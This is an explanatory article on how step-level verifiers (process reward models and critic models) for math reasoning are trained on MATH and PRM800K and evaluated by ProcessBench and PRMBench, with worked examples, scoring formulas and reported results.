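# Step-level verifier benchmarks built from MATH and PRM800K: what ProcessBench and PRMBench measure and predict

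## What step-level verifiers are and where MATH and PRM800K come in

A step-level verifier is a model that judges each step of a worked solution. The most common kind is the process reward model (PRM), which scores each step for correctness. Developers use these scores to choose among finished answers, to steer a language model as it writes, or to reward it during training. All of these uses depend on the verifier's ability to tell correct steps from incorrect ones. Two benchmarks measure this ability in mathematics. *ProcessBench* comes from the Qwen team at Alibaba (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), and *PRMBench* comes from Fudan University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and other institutions (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025).

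Both benchmarks draw on older datasets. MATH is a set of competition problems from 2021. PRM800K, which OpenAI published in 2023, contains human judgements on the individual steps of solutions to MATH problems. Researchers also train PRMs on these datasets, so their contents affect both the verifiers and the benchmarks that test them.

### One solution, four steps

Suppose a language model tries to solve the equation 3(x − 2) = 2x + 5, whose solution is x = 11, and answers as follows:

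1. Expand the left side: 3x − 6 = 2x + 5.
2. Subtract 2x from both sides: x − 6 = 5.
3. Move the 6 to the right side: x = 5 − 6.
4. So x = −1.

Step 3 is wrong because the 6 should change sign when it moves to the other side of the equation. Step 4 is harder to classify because its arithmetic is correct but it starts from the false equation in step 3. Zheng and colleagues cite this ambiguity as the reason to ask only for the earliest error in a solution, and most labelling schemes do the same.

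The model that wrote the solution is called the policy model. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy chooses the next action. Here, the action is writing the next step, given the problem and the steps so far.

An outcome reward model, or ORM, gives the whole solution one score. Its training labels usually come from a check of the final answer, so this solution would count as a negative example (−1 is not 11), but the label wouldn't show which step was wrong. A PRM gives four scores instead, perhaps 0.98, 0.97, 0.05 and 0.20, and the sharp drop marks step 3. Most PRMs are language models with a changed output. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained theirs to predict a single label after the last token of each step, so one pass over the solution yields every score. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical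 Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) replaced the part of the network that predicts the next word with a small one that outputs a number.

A critic model does the same job without special training. It is a general language model prompted to go through the solution and find the error. It replies in words and can explain that the 6 should have been added.

The oldest use of a verifier is best-of-N selection, which samples N solutions from the policy model, scores each one, and keeps the one with the highest score. An ORM's score can be used directly, but a PRM's step scores must first be combined into one number. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them, which gives the estimated probability that every step is correct. The scores above multiply to about 0.01, while a solution with 0.95 on each of its four steps gets about 0.81 and ranks higher. Using the lowest step score instead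 changed their results by less than a percentage point. The product slightly penalizes long solutions, since every extra factor below one lowers it. Best-of-N is usually compared with majority voting, which takes the most frequent final answer among the same N solutions and needs no verifier.

### MATH

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a dataset of 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions such as the AMC 10, the AMC 12 and the AIME. The training set has 7,500 problems and the test set has 5,000. The problems cover seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, and have difficulty levels from 1 to 5. Each comes with a full written solution.

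MATH became so useful for later work on verifiers because of the form of its answers. Every solution ends in a final answer inside a box, and formatting rules specify how to write it, such as with fractions in lowest terms and polynomials in decreasing order of degree. A program can therefore find the answer in a model's output and compare it with the reference, after allowing for harmless differences such as 0.5 against 1/2. This check takes little enough compute to run on millions of solutions, but it ignores the steps that lead to the answer.

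In 2021 the MATH problems were very hard for language models. The best model in the original paper, a version of GPT-2, solved 6.9% of them, while a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18 of the 20 he was given. The problems are no longer very hard for language models. By January 2025 Zhang and colleagues reported 87.1% on MATH for an open model with 7 billion parameters, using only majority voting over eight sampled answers.

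### PRM800K

Work on step labels began with easier problems. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, by Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Annotators marked the first major mistake in a model's solution, which produced labels on 1,560 solutions to 530 problems. These human step labels improved final-answer accuracy very little. When reward models chose among 96 samples from the same policy model, 14.8% of final answers were wrong with the ORM and 14.1% with the PRM.

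Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger base model, harder problems and far more labels. Their training set, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 MATH problems. The public release is larger, at 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions, because it also includes quality-control items and unfinished labels. All the solutions came from one generator, the base GPT-4 model, which OpenAI fine-tuned on correct MATH solutions to put each step on its own line. The data therefore show only how one model family reasons and makes mistakes, in one format.

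Annotators, who saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, gave each step one of three labels. In the paper's main text, a positive step is correct and reasonable, a negative step is incorrect or unreasonable, and a neutral step is ambiguous, for example because it is subtly misleading, or technically valid but a poor idea. In the appendix on labelling instructions, a neutral step is correct, reasonable and easy to verify, a positive step also makes progress towards the solution, and all other steps are negative. A true statement that makes no progress is therefore neutral under the appendix's definitions but arguably positive under the main text's. Anyone who trains on PRM800K has to decide how to treat neutral steps, and OpenAI counted them as correct.

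For nearly all of the data, labelling stops at the first negative step. In the example above, an annotator would mark steps 1 and 2 positive and step 3 negative, and leave step 4 unlabelled. OpenAI chose this rule for two reasons. It kept the comparison with outcome supervision simple, since both methods show that a wrong solution contains a mistake and only the step labels also show where it is. It also held down labelling costs, because without an answer key, checking a solution already means looking for its first mistake.

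OpenAI selected the solutions for labeling rather than sampling them at random from the generator's output. Labeling a solution with an obvious error yields little information, so the team looked for convincing wrong-answer solutions, which reached a wrong final answer but scored highly under the best PRM at the time. That PRM misjudged at least one step in each. In each of the main phase's ten rounds, the team sampled many solutions per problem, ranked them with the current PRM, sent the highest-scoring wrong ones to annotators, and retrained the PRM on the enlarged data. An earlier phase, in which annotators compared alternative next steps, supplied about 5% of the labels.

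Because of this selection, only 14.2% of the solutions reach the correct answer. Even so, 73.1% of the labelled steps are correct, since a wrong solution usually starts with several sound steps. OpenAI estimated that the strategy was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling randomly chosen solutions, based on smaller experiments in which the large PRM supplied the labels instead of human annotators.

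OpenAI also changed MATH's split between training and test problems. As the project grew, annotators began to label several solutions to the same training problem, and the team worried about overfitting to the 7,500 problems that Hendrycks and colleagues had set aside for training. It therefore moved 4,500 of the 5,000 test problems into the training set, bringing it to 12,000. The remaining 500, chosen uniformly at random, became the new test set, now known as MATH-500. Training on PRM800K thus exposes a PRM to labelled solutions to most of the official MATH test problems, which matters for any benchmark that uses them. MATH-500 is still a standard test set. For example, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports results on it for both best-of-N selection and step-by-step search.

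Lightman and colleagues solved 78.2% of those 500 problems by having the PRM choose among 1,860 samples per problem. The PRM beat both the ORM and majority voting, and its lead grew with the number of samples. The comparison was confounded, as the researchers acknowledge, because the two reward models learned from different solutions and the ORM's training set was ten times larger. When they trained small models on identical solutions, step labels still gave better results. The 78.2% score is long out of date. The paper's lasting effect was to persuade many groups that step labels were worth having, though few of them could pay for 800,000 labels.

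### Monte Carlo labelling

Within the year, *Math-Shepherd* (2023) introduced a cheaper alternative, a PRM trained without human annotation. Generating its labels requires only problems with known answers and a language model to continue partial solutions.

1. A policy model writes a solution, and a program splits it into steps.
2. For each step, the program cuts the solution off just after it, and a model writes K fresh completions from that point.
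3. The program compares the final answer of each completion with the reference answer and counts the matches; call the count c.
4. The count becomes the label. A soft label is the fraction c/K. A hard label is 1 if at least one completion succeeded (c ≥ 1) and 0 if none did.

Suppose K is 8 in the example. From the end of step 2, where x − 6 = 5, seven completions might reach 11 and one might make a mistake. The soft label is then 7/8 and the hard label is 1. From the end of step 3, where x = 5 − 6, most completions will answer −1, but one might substitute −1 into the original equation, notice that it fails, start again and reach 11. Step 3 then gets a soft label of 1/8 and a hard label of 1, so hard labelling counts it as correct even though it is wrong.

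A correct step can also be labelled wrong if the completing model is too weak to finish the problem from there. Zhang and colleagues trace both faults to confusing a step's correctness with its value. A PRM should assess whether the current step is correct, which doesn't depend on the model that completes the solution. Monte Carlo labelling instead estimates how likely a particular model is to succeed from that step, which reinforcement learning calls a value. The two often agree, but an error that is easy to notice and repair can have a high value, and a correct opening to a very hard problem can have a low one. Zhang and colleagues tried thresholds from 1/8 to 7/8 and found that results got worse as the threshold rose, so they kept the lenient rule that one success is enough, even though a stricter threshold might exclude more lucky recoveries.

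The method spread despite this because nobody has to read the solutions. It takes a lot of computation (a ten-step solution with eight completions per step needs eighty completions), but computation is easier to scale up than skilled annotation. Zhang and colleagues began with about 500,000 problems and six to eight solutions to each, or at least three million solutions, compared with PRM800K's 75,000. They later had a large language model look for the first error as well, and kept a solution only if the model and the Monte Carlo labels agreed on where that error was. About 40% of a set of 860,000 passed this filter. Monte Carlo labels are still in use in 2026, and *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) starts from the same soft and hard estimates.

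### Why separate benchmarks appeared

By late 2024, there were many PRMs, most of them trained on labels that no person had checked. The usual way to compare them was still best-of-N selection, which checks only whether the chosen solution has the right final answer.

Best-of-N selection is an odd test for a model meant to judge steps, because it counts only the final answer. A student who cancels the sixes in 16/64 gets 1/4, which is correct, by an invalid method. A good PRM should give this solution a low score, but doing so doesn't improve its best-of-N result and may lower it, if the solution it ranks higher has sounder reasoning but a slip at the end. A PRM that misses the fault is not penalized. Zhang and colleagues had people check right-answer solutions from a current policy model and found that a substantial share had wrong steps, so the problem also occurs in model output. Zheng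 and colleagues add that a best-of-N result depends heavily on the policy model that supplies the candidates, which makes it hard to tell how much of the result is due to the verifier.

A direct test needs complete solutions with trustworthy step labels, and there were fewer of these than the size of PRM800K suggests. Its annotators stopped at the first error, so most of the wrong solutions in its test portion end there, which makes the error's position obvious. Zheng and colleagues counted only 90 usable complete solutions. Other benchmarks for reward models mostly suited ORMs and had no step labels, as *Socratic-PRMBench* (2025), a later benchmark of the same family, also observes. Some did have them, including MR-GSM8K, with 2,999 human-annotated cases, and MR-Ben, with 5,975. Song and colleagues include both in their comparison, but class neither as a benchmark for PRMs and note that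 neither distinguishes between types of error.

ProcessBench (Zheng et al.) uses problems from four public test sets, including MATH, which supplies 1,000 of its 3,400 cases. Open models wrote new solutions to these problems, and paid experts found the first error in each. PRMBench (Song et al.) starts with PRM800K solutions that annotators had marked as correct throughout, and uses GPT-4o to write errors into them.

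## ProcessBench, where experts mark the first error in model-written solutions

Each of the 3,400 cases in ProcessBench contains a problem, a language model's solution cut into steps, and a number marking the first wrong step. The Qwen team released the benchmark in December 2024, and Zheng and colleagues presented it at the ACL conference on computational linguistics in July 2025.

### Building the cases

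ProcessBench takes its problems from the test sets of four public datasets. It has 400 cases from GSM8K, the grade-school word problems that Uesato and colleagues used, and 1,000 each from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The last two are collections of olympiad-level problems.

Zheng and colleagues generated the solutions with twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families, ranging from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The solutions therefore vary much more in style than those in PRM800K, which all came from one generator. The team used only eight of the models for the two olympiad subsets, leaving out the weaker ones. The MATH subset has solutions from ten models because a bug in the team's code excluded Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct.

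Researchers usually treat a blank line as the boundary between steps in a solution, but the twelve models used blank lines very differently. Some put one after almost every formula, which produced many short fragments, while others put several pieces of reasoning in one long paragraph. The team therefore removed all line breaks and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct insert new ones where a complete step of reasoning ended. It changed the content of fewer than 0.5% of the solutions, and the team dropped any whose final answer changed. As a result, the steps in ProcessBench are more regular than those a PRM scores in raw model output.

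To include both sound and faulty solutions, the team balanced the set between correct and incorrect final answers. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct compared each final answer with the reference, and the team drew equal numbers of right-answer and wrong-answer solutions, 200 of each for GSM8K and 500 of each for every other subset. It also sampled across generators so that neither the weakest nor the strongest models dominated.

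Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics then looked for the first error in each solution. They first had to pass an exam and complete a tutorial. They still hesitated over olympiad problems they weren't sure how to solve, which slowed the work and lowered its quality. The team therefore gave them the reference solutions as well as the answers, and told them to keep checking the model's solution step by step. The team kept a solution only if three experts agreed on its label.

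### The task

Each case consists of a problem P and a solution S = {s₀, …, sₙ₋₁} with n steps. The verifier must output one index i from {−1, 0, …, n−1}. The value −1 means every step is correct, and any other value means the earliest error is in step sᵢ. Counting starts at zero, so the equation in the previous section, which goes wrong in its third step, would have the label 2.

In one example from MATH, the problem is to find the integer n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. Qwen2-7B-Instruct's solution first states that cosine repeats every 360° (step 0), then subtracts 360° from 568° to get 208° (step 1). Step 2 states that cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which is false because the two sides have opposite signs, and so replaces cos 208° with cos(−28°). The solution then uses the evenness of cosine to get cos 28°. The correct value of n is 152, and the label is 2 because the first error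 is in step 2.

Zheng and colleagues gave the experts four examples of what counts as an error:

- **Mathematical errors** are wrong calculations, wrong algebra or misapplied formulas.
- **Logical errors** are invalid deductions, unwarranted assumptions or flawed reasoning.
- **Conceptual errors** are misunderstandings of the problem or of a mathematical concept.
- **Completeness errors** are missing conditions, constraints or justifications that affect whether the solution is valid.

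The list was only a guide, and the experts could use their own judgement about other faults. They did not record the type of error they found, because the team thought sorting errors into categories was impractical. A ProcessBench score therefore can't be broken down by error type.

The last step of the cosine example is ambiguous in the same way as step 4 of the equation, because the cosine is even but the step continues from a false statement. Labeling only the index of the first error avoids having to decide whether such a step is correct. The format also suits both kinds of verifier, since a critic model can write the index directly and a tester can get it from a PRM's scores.

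*Hard2Verify* (2025), a later benchmark of olympiad-level solutions, has verifiers judge every step and describes ProcessBench's restriction to the first error as a limitation. A solution with three independent mistakes counts as only one test in ProcessBench. ProcessBench also doesn't check the scores a PRM gives to steps after the first error, even though those scores affect the product or minimum used to rank the solution in best-of-N selection.

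### How the F1 score works

For each subset, Zheng and colleagues compute two accuracies. The first, a, is the share of flawed solutions for which the verifier gives exactly the right index. An answer that is one step off counts as wrong. The second, b, is the share of fully correct solutions for which it answers −1. The ProcessBench F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

The more familiar F1 combines precision and recall, so the two quantities are not interchangeable even though they share a name.

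The team trained its own PRM by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on PRM800K, after removing the training samples whose problems appear in ProcessBench. On the MATH subset, this PRM found the first error in 48.0% of the flawed solutions and passed 90.1% of the correct ones, for an F1 of 2 × 48.0 × 90.1 / (48.0 + 90.1) = 62.6. Llama-3-70B, prompted as a critic, passed 93.3% of the correct solutions but located the error in only 13.0% of the flawed ones, for an F1 of 2 × 13.0 × 93.3 / (13.0 + 93.3) = 22.8. An ordinary average would have given it about 53, which is too high for a verifier that fails on about seven in eight flawed solutions.

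The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two accuracies, so it penalises verifiers that approve or reject nearly everything. A verifier that always answered −1 (no error) would score zero. Llama-3.1-8B gave the right index for 41.9% of the flawed MATH solutions, almost as many as the PRM trained on PRM800K, but it passed only 2.7% of the correct ones, so its F1 was 5.1. Guessing an early step is fairly often correct on flawed solutions, because many errors in GSM8K and MATH fall in steps 0 to 3. Flawed MATH solutions have 6.8 steps on average.

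The headline figure is the unweighted average of the four subset scores, so MATH counts for a quarter of it, as does GSM8K with its 400 cases.

A PRM outputs a series of scores, so the tester sets a threshold and takes the first step whose score falls below it, or −1 if none does. With a threshold of 0.5, the scores 0.98, 0.97, 0.05 and 0.20 from the earlier example give index 2. Most of the PRMs in the original evaluation already classified each step as correct or incorrect, so Zheng and colleagues used those predictions. Two PRMs from the company Skywork produced scores with no obvious cut-off. For these, the team chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 on GSM8K and used it on all four subsets.

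That choice favours the Skywork models on GSM8K, where the threshold was fitted to the test cases, and may hurt them elsewhere. When the team gave each subset its own best threshold, the score of Skywork's 7-billion-parameter PRM rose from 53.6 to 54.4 on MATH and from 22.9 to 27.1 on OlympiadBench, so a poor threshold explains only a small part of its weakness on hard problems. Not all later papers follow the same procedure. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* uses a fixed threshold of 0.5.

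### Right answers with wrong steps

Because the team balanced the set by final answer, it could count how many solutions with a correct final answer contained a reasoning error. The experts found errors in 7 of the 200 such solutions for GSM8K (3.5%), 94 of 500 for MATH (18.8%), 161 of 500 for OlympiadBench (32.2%) and 259 of 500 for Omni-MATH (51.8%), which has the hardest problems. The error rate rose with difficulty for every generator, and none stood out as much worse than the rest.

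These percentages describe a deliberately balanced mixture of 2024 models, and a single current model could do better or worse. They also depend on a broad definition of error. A solution that relies on a pattern seen in small cases without proving it has a completeness error, even if the pattern holds, and models have many chances to make this error on olympiad problems. Some of the rise from MATH to Omni-MATH may therefore come from missing justification, but ProcessBench doesn't label error types, so we can't tell how much.

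The finding matters for any method that relies on final answers. For example, if models often reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, Monte Carlo labelling gives positive labels to many wrong steps. Zheng and colleagues also see a limitation in reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer, since it gives such solutions full reward.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often PRMs located the error in the 521 ProcessBench solutions with a right answer but a wrong step. Two of their PRMs started from the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. The one trained on PRM800K's human labels found the error in 50.0% of the 94 MATH cases, about the same as its 48.0% on all flawed MATH solutions. The one trained on Math-Shepherd's Monte Carlo labels found it in 9.6%, about half its rate of 18.9% on all flawed MATH solutions. On Omni-MATH, it found the error in only three of 259 cases (1.2%).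 This is consistent with Monte Carlo labels training a PRM to miss errors that don't change the final answer, although the two training sets also contain different solutions.

### Scores since the launch

Zheng and colleagues published the results in the first six rows of the table below, and Zhang and colleagues published the next two in January 2025. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports the last row, for a PRM that writes an analysis before it judges each step. The PRM reads the whole solution, including later steps, along with its own earlier verdicts.

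| Verifier | Type | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | PRM | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | PRM | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | PRM | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o | critic | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | critic | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
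| o1-mini | critic | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | PRM | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | PRM | 87.3 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
| GPRM-14B | PRM | 74.7 | 79.3 | 73.9 | 75.3 | 75.8 |

The PRMs available when ProcessBench was released did poorly on it. The best of them, Skywork-PRM-7B, did respectably on GSM8K but scored more than two thirds lower on the olympiad subsets. The PRM that the Qwen team had trained on PRM800K did much better on those subsets, though its training data contained only MATH problems. General models with no special training as verifiers did better still. o1-mini, a small OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, had the highest score by a wide margin.

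The table's comparison between critics is uneven. The scores for open critics, including QwQ-32B-Preview (an early reasoning model from the Qwen team), come from a majority vote over eight sampled answers, while GPT-4o and o1-mini each answered once. Zheng and colleagues also report the open models' scores with greedy decoding, in which the model answers once and always takes the most probable next token. With greedy decoding, QwQ-32B-Preview's four scores average 49.1, well below GPT-4o's 61.9. This isn't a fair comparison either, because greedy decoding may suit a reasoning model badly, but the claim that QwQ had caught up with GPT-4o depended on the extra samples. Voting doesn't help every critic. It lowered Llama-3-70B's score on MATH from 33.6 to 22.8, probably because votes for an error split between several positions while votes for −1 (no error) all count together.

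Why did the PRMs generalise so poorly? Zheng and colleagues blamed Monte Carlo labels, both for the faulty solutions they approve and for their dependence on the particular model that completes the solutions. Their evidence was indirect, since the PRMs differed in much more than their labels. Zhang and colleagues then ran a closer test. They labelled the same 860,000 solutions in two ways and trained a PRM on each version. Monte Carlo labels gave an average F1 of 40.1, and labels from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, prompted to check each step, gave 46.5. The PRM trained on PRM800K, the smallest of these datasets, still led with 56.5. Monte Carlo labels came out ahead only on GSM8K, with 74.0 against 68.2 for the human labels. (Best-of-N selection ranked the same PRMs differently.)

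These results led Zhang and colleagues to combine the two kinds of label in the filter described in the previous section. They trained two PRMs on the filtered data. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 73.5, higher than GPT-4o and every open critic they tested, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3.

PRM scores have changed little since. GPRM-14B scores 75.8. Its 4-billion-parameter version scores 74.3, the same as GenPRM-7B, an earlier PRM that also writes out its reasoning. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues leave both Qwen2.5-Math-PRM models out of their ProcessBench comparison, though the 72-billion-parameter model would have ranked first among the PRMs. In September 2026, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* still listed a Qwen2.5-Math-PRM model as the strongest overall, although the paper's own method scored higher on the MATH subset.

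Much of the recent work aims for a good score with less supervision or a smaller model. *ScalePRM* (2025) reaches 67.5 with a PRM whose training labels come from repeated checks by a language model that doesn't see the reference answers. When that model was given the reference answer, its labels were slightly worse and the score fell to 66.4, because it tended to approve flawed steps whenever the final answer was right. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) uses the solutions in PRM800K without the human labels. It derives a training signal from the probabilities that a language model assigns to "correct" and "incorrect" after each step. The resulting PRM averages about 48 and scores 52.6 on MATH, compared with 42.8 for the same base model judging each solution separately and 62.6 for the PRM trained with the human labels.

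Critics have improved too. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) describes a way to control how strictly a model checks a solution by adjusting its internal activations. With this adjustment and an improved prompt, Qwen3-8B scores 72.3 without long reasoning before its answer, which is higher than the larger Qwen3-14B. This matches the result QwQ-32B-Preview achieved in 2024 with eight long attempts.

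### Whether the test still separates strong models

ProcessBench still distinguishes between PRMs, whose averages in the table range from about 30 to 78, and between weak and strong critics. It no longer distinguishes well between strong reasoning models.

*OPV* (Wu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence. It tested several large open models on ProcessBench, using a vote over eight answers, and scored them by three standards. The strict standard requires the exact step of the first error, the middle one also accepts a neighbouring step, and the loose one requires only that the model flag an error anywhere in a flawed solution. By the strict standard, DeepSeek-R1-0528, Qwen3-Max-Preview and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b got 83.2%, 84.4% and 84.7% of all 3,400 cases right. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the order of the three is weak evidence of which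 model is best.

Their F1 combines precision and recall on correct solutions, so it isn't comparable with the figures in the table, but the accuracies they publish for each subset can be converted to ProcessBench F1. For gpt-oss-120b, this gives about 90 on MATH and about 83 on OlympiadBench, compared with 88.9 and 87.2 for o1-mini. The prompts and the number of samples differ, but a strong open model from 2025 evidently scores in the same range as o1-mini from a year earlier, and there is little room for higher scores on MATH.

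On ProcessBench's MATH subset, gpt-oss-120b accepted only about two of the 594 flawed solutions as correct. Wu and colleagues conclude that the benchmark is saturated for detecting whether an error exists. They attribute this to the models that wrote the solutions, arguing that models that answer without a long chain of thought make fairly elementary mistakes, while newer reasoning models make subtler ones.

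High scores by the loose standard on MATH could also come largely from skill at solving problems, because half the solutions in the set have wrong final answers. Every wrong-answer solution in ProcessBench contains an error, but only 94 of the 500 right-answer solutions for MATH do. A model that solved each problem itself and compared final answers, without checking the steps, would therefore correctly classify 906 of the 1,000 MATH cases as flawed or sound. The same shortcut would correctly classify only 741 of the 1,000 Omni-MATH cases. gpt-oss-120b scored 95.4% there with the reference solution in its prompt, so it must also have been finding faults in the reasoning.

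Naming the exact step remains difficult. On Omni-MATH, again with the reference solution, gpt-oss-120b was right in 76.9% of cases by the strict standard and 85.8% when a neighbouring step also counted. Most of its failures were thus disagreements with the experts about where a solution first goes wrong. The experts may be wrong in some of these cases, since Zheng and colleagues warn that labels on olympiad problems may be inaccurate.

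Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, chose a harder benchmark, Hard2Verify, over ProcessBench for testing current frontier models. They consider two of ProcessBench's four problem sources effectively saturated, and they note that its problems have been public long enough for models to have seen them in training. Its solutions are also short by current standards, averaging about 510 tokens for MATH and 760 for the olympiad subsets. Hard2Verify has 200 solutions by frontier models to recent competition problems, averaging about 2,000 tokens.

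Hard2Verify scores a verifier by the harmonic mean of the share of wrong steps it catches and the share of correct steps it passes. GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 69.5, a far wider spread than among the leading open models on ProcessBench. Opus 4.6 was usually right when it flagged a step but missed more than a third of the errors. The strongest PRMs in the original Hard2Verify evaluation scored between 35 and 60.

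## PRMBench, where a language model plants errors in PRM800K solutions

Unlike ProcessBench, PRMBench records what kind of mistake a solution contains, because Song and colleagues chose the type before GPT-4o wrote the mistake into the solution. The benchmark has 6,216 cases with 83,456 step labels, and a verifier has to judge every step, not just find the first error.

### Building the cases

The original solutions come from PRM800K's training and test sets, so they may be in the training data of any PRM trained on that dataset. For each solution, GPT-4o received the problem, the answer, the correct steps and a description of one type of flaw. It could change steps, add steps or alter the problem, as long as the new solution looked plausible.

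One of the original problems is to find how many dollars 1,000,000 lire is worth if an Italian ice cream costs 1,200 lire or $1.50. The correct solution divides 1.50 by 1,200, multiplies by 1,000,000 and gets 1,250. In one flawed version, a new step after this result introduces a 10% transaction fee that isn't in the problem, and the solution ends with 1,375.

GPT-4o returned each new solution with a list of the steps it had changed, a list of the steps that were now wrong, and a short explanation, so the labels come from the same model that wrote the errors. The published prompt includes an instruction to list the steps that contain errors, but no rule for a later step that follows correctly from a false one.

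A program then discarded outputs that lacked the required structure. Five volunteers checked 10% of the cases and judged over 92% of the modifications correct.

The finished solutions average 13.4 steps, compared with 7.1 in ProcessBench. On average, 2.1 of the 13.4 steps are wrong (about 16%), and the first error comes around step 8.

### The nine categories

Song and colleagues sort the cases into nine categories in three groups. In the table below, the first two categories belong to the simplicity group, the next four to soundness and the last three to sensitivity. Each category has between 750 and 758 cases, except the last, which has 165.

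| Category | Flaw | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-redundancy | An unnecessary step | After finding that 1.50/1200 = 0.00125, the solution calculates it again. |
| Non-circular logic | Reasoning that loops back to its starting point | Given x² − x − 1 = 0, the solution assumes that x³ − 2x + 1 = 2, substitutes this back in and declares it confirmed. |
| Empirical soundness | A statement that contradicts the facts | The solution adds the 10% transaction fee. |
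| Step consistency | A step that contradicts another step | The solution derives x² = x + 1 but later substitutes x² = x − 1. |
| Domain consistency | A rule that holds elsewhere but not here | The solution replaces x³ with the cube root of x. |
| Confidence invariance | A false statement made with great confidence | After correctly finding 1,250, the solution insists that the product is 12,500. |
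| Prerequisite sensitivity | A missing condition | The solution treats (√(x − 3))² = 5 as \|x − 3\| = 5 and accepts x = −2, for which the root is not a real number. |
| Deception resistance | A subtly altered statement that looks right | The solution applies the mean value theorem to a function with three components, for which it can fail. |
| Multi-solution consistency | None | One solution finds the price of a pencil in dollars, another in cents, and both are correct. |

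The categories overlap. Song and colleagues define domain inconsistency and overconfidence as special types of counterfactual statement, and counterfactual statements are also the flaw in the empirical soundness category. Their example for domain consistency, x³ = ∛x, fits its category poorly because it holds only when x is −1, 0 or 1, so it doesn't look like a rule borrowed from another area of mathematics. A low score in one of these categories is therefore only a rough guide to what a verifier can't do.

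In the first category, redundancy counts as a fault even when the mathematics is correct. ProcessBench's four types of error don't include redundancy, so its experts would probably have labelled the solution that repeats a division as error-free. OpenAI counted neutral steps as correct when it trained its PRM on PRM800K. A PRM trained this way learns to accept the steps that PRMBench labels as errors.

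The scores fit this explanation. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B flags only 5.4% of the redundant steps and scores 50.4 in the category. ReasonEval-7B, a PRM designed to rate redundancy as well as validity, scores 61.0, the highest of any PRM. Song and colleagues suggest training PRMs on fewer neutral steps to make them more sensitive to redundancy.

That could also teach them to penalise useful checks. In the same redundancy example, PRMBench counts a step that double-checks the final multiplication as a fault. In the multi-solution example, the second solution ends by substituting the pencil's price back into both original equations, and those steps count as correct. The substitution is more informative than a repeated multiplication, but the difference a verifier has to detect is subtle.

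Unlike the other categories, multi-solution consistency has no wrong steps to find. QwQ-32B-Preview wrote new solutions to the problems, and Song and colleagues removed the incorrect ones. A verifier that approves every step therefore gets a perfect score. MetaMath-13B, a mathematics model prompted as a critic, flags only 6.3% of the wrong steps in the whole benchmark but scores 99.5 in this category. The human volunteers scored 96.2, lower than many of the models.

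Near-perfect scores in this category also inflate the sensitivity average, because the category counts for a third of it despite having only 165 of the 1,671 cases. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B averages 77.0 for sensitivity, higher than its 73.9 for soundness, but its sensitivity average falls to about 66 when this category is excluded.

### How PRMScore works

The verifier classifies each step as correct or wrong, using a threshold chosen for each model where its output is a number. Four counts then determine the score:

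- a is the number of correct steps it approves.
- d is the number of wrong steps it detects.
- f is the number of correct steps it flags by mistake.
- m is the number of wrong steps it misses.

There are two F1 scores, one for each kind of step. Unlike ProcessBench F1, both are the usual combination of precision and recall:

F1 for correct steps = 2a / (2a + f + m)

F1 for wrong steps = 2d / (2d + f + m)

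PRMScore = w₁ × F1 for wrong steps + w₂ × F1 for correct steps

Song and colleagues say only that they chose the weights to separate the models as much as possible, but their results fit w₁ = w₂ = 0.5. For example, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B has an F1 of 91.4 for correct steps and 45.1 for wrong ones, which average to its published score of 68.2. *Socratic-PRMBench* uses the same formula and gives both weights as 0.5.

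The next table compares four possible responses to a ten-step solution in which steps 6 and 7 are wrong. PRMBench calculates its score over all the steps in the benchmark, but a single solution is enough to show how its scoring differs from ProcessBench's.

| Steps flagged | PRMScore | First error found, as ProcessBench requires |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 80.4 | Yes |
| 7 | 80.4 | No |
| 6, 7, 9 and 10 | 76.2 | Yes |
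| None | 44.4 | No |

Flagging only step 6 and flagging only step 7 earn the same PRMScore, since each response catches one of the two wrong steps. Only the first is correct under ProcessBench. The false alarms at steps 9 and 10 in the third response lower its PRMScore but don't affect its ProcessBench result. PRMScore is thus better suited to uses that depend on every step's score, and ProcessBench F1 is better suited to finding where a solution goes wrong.

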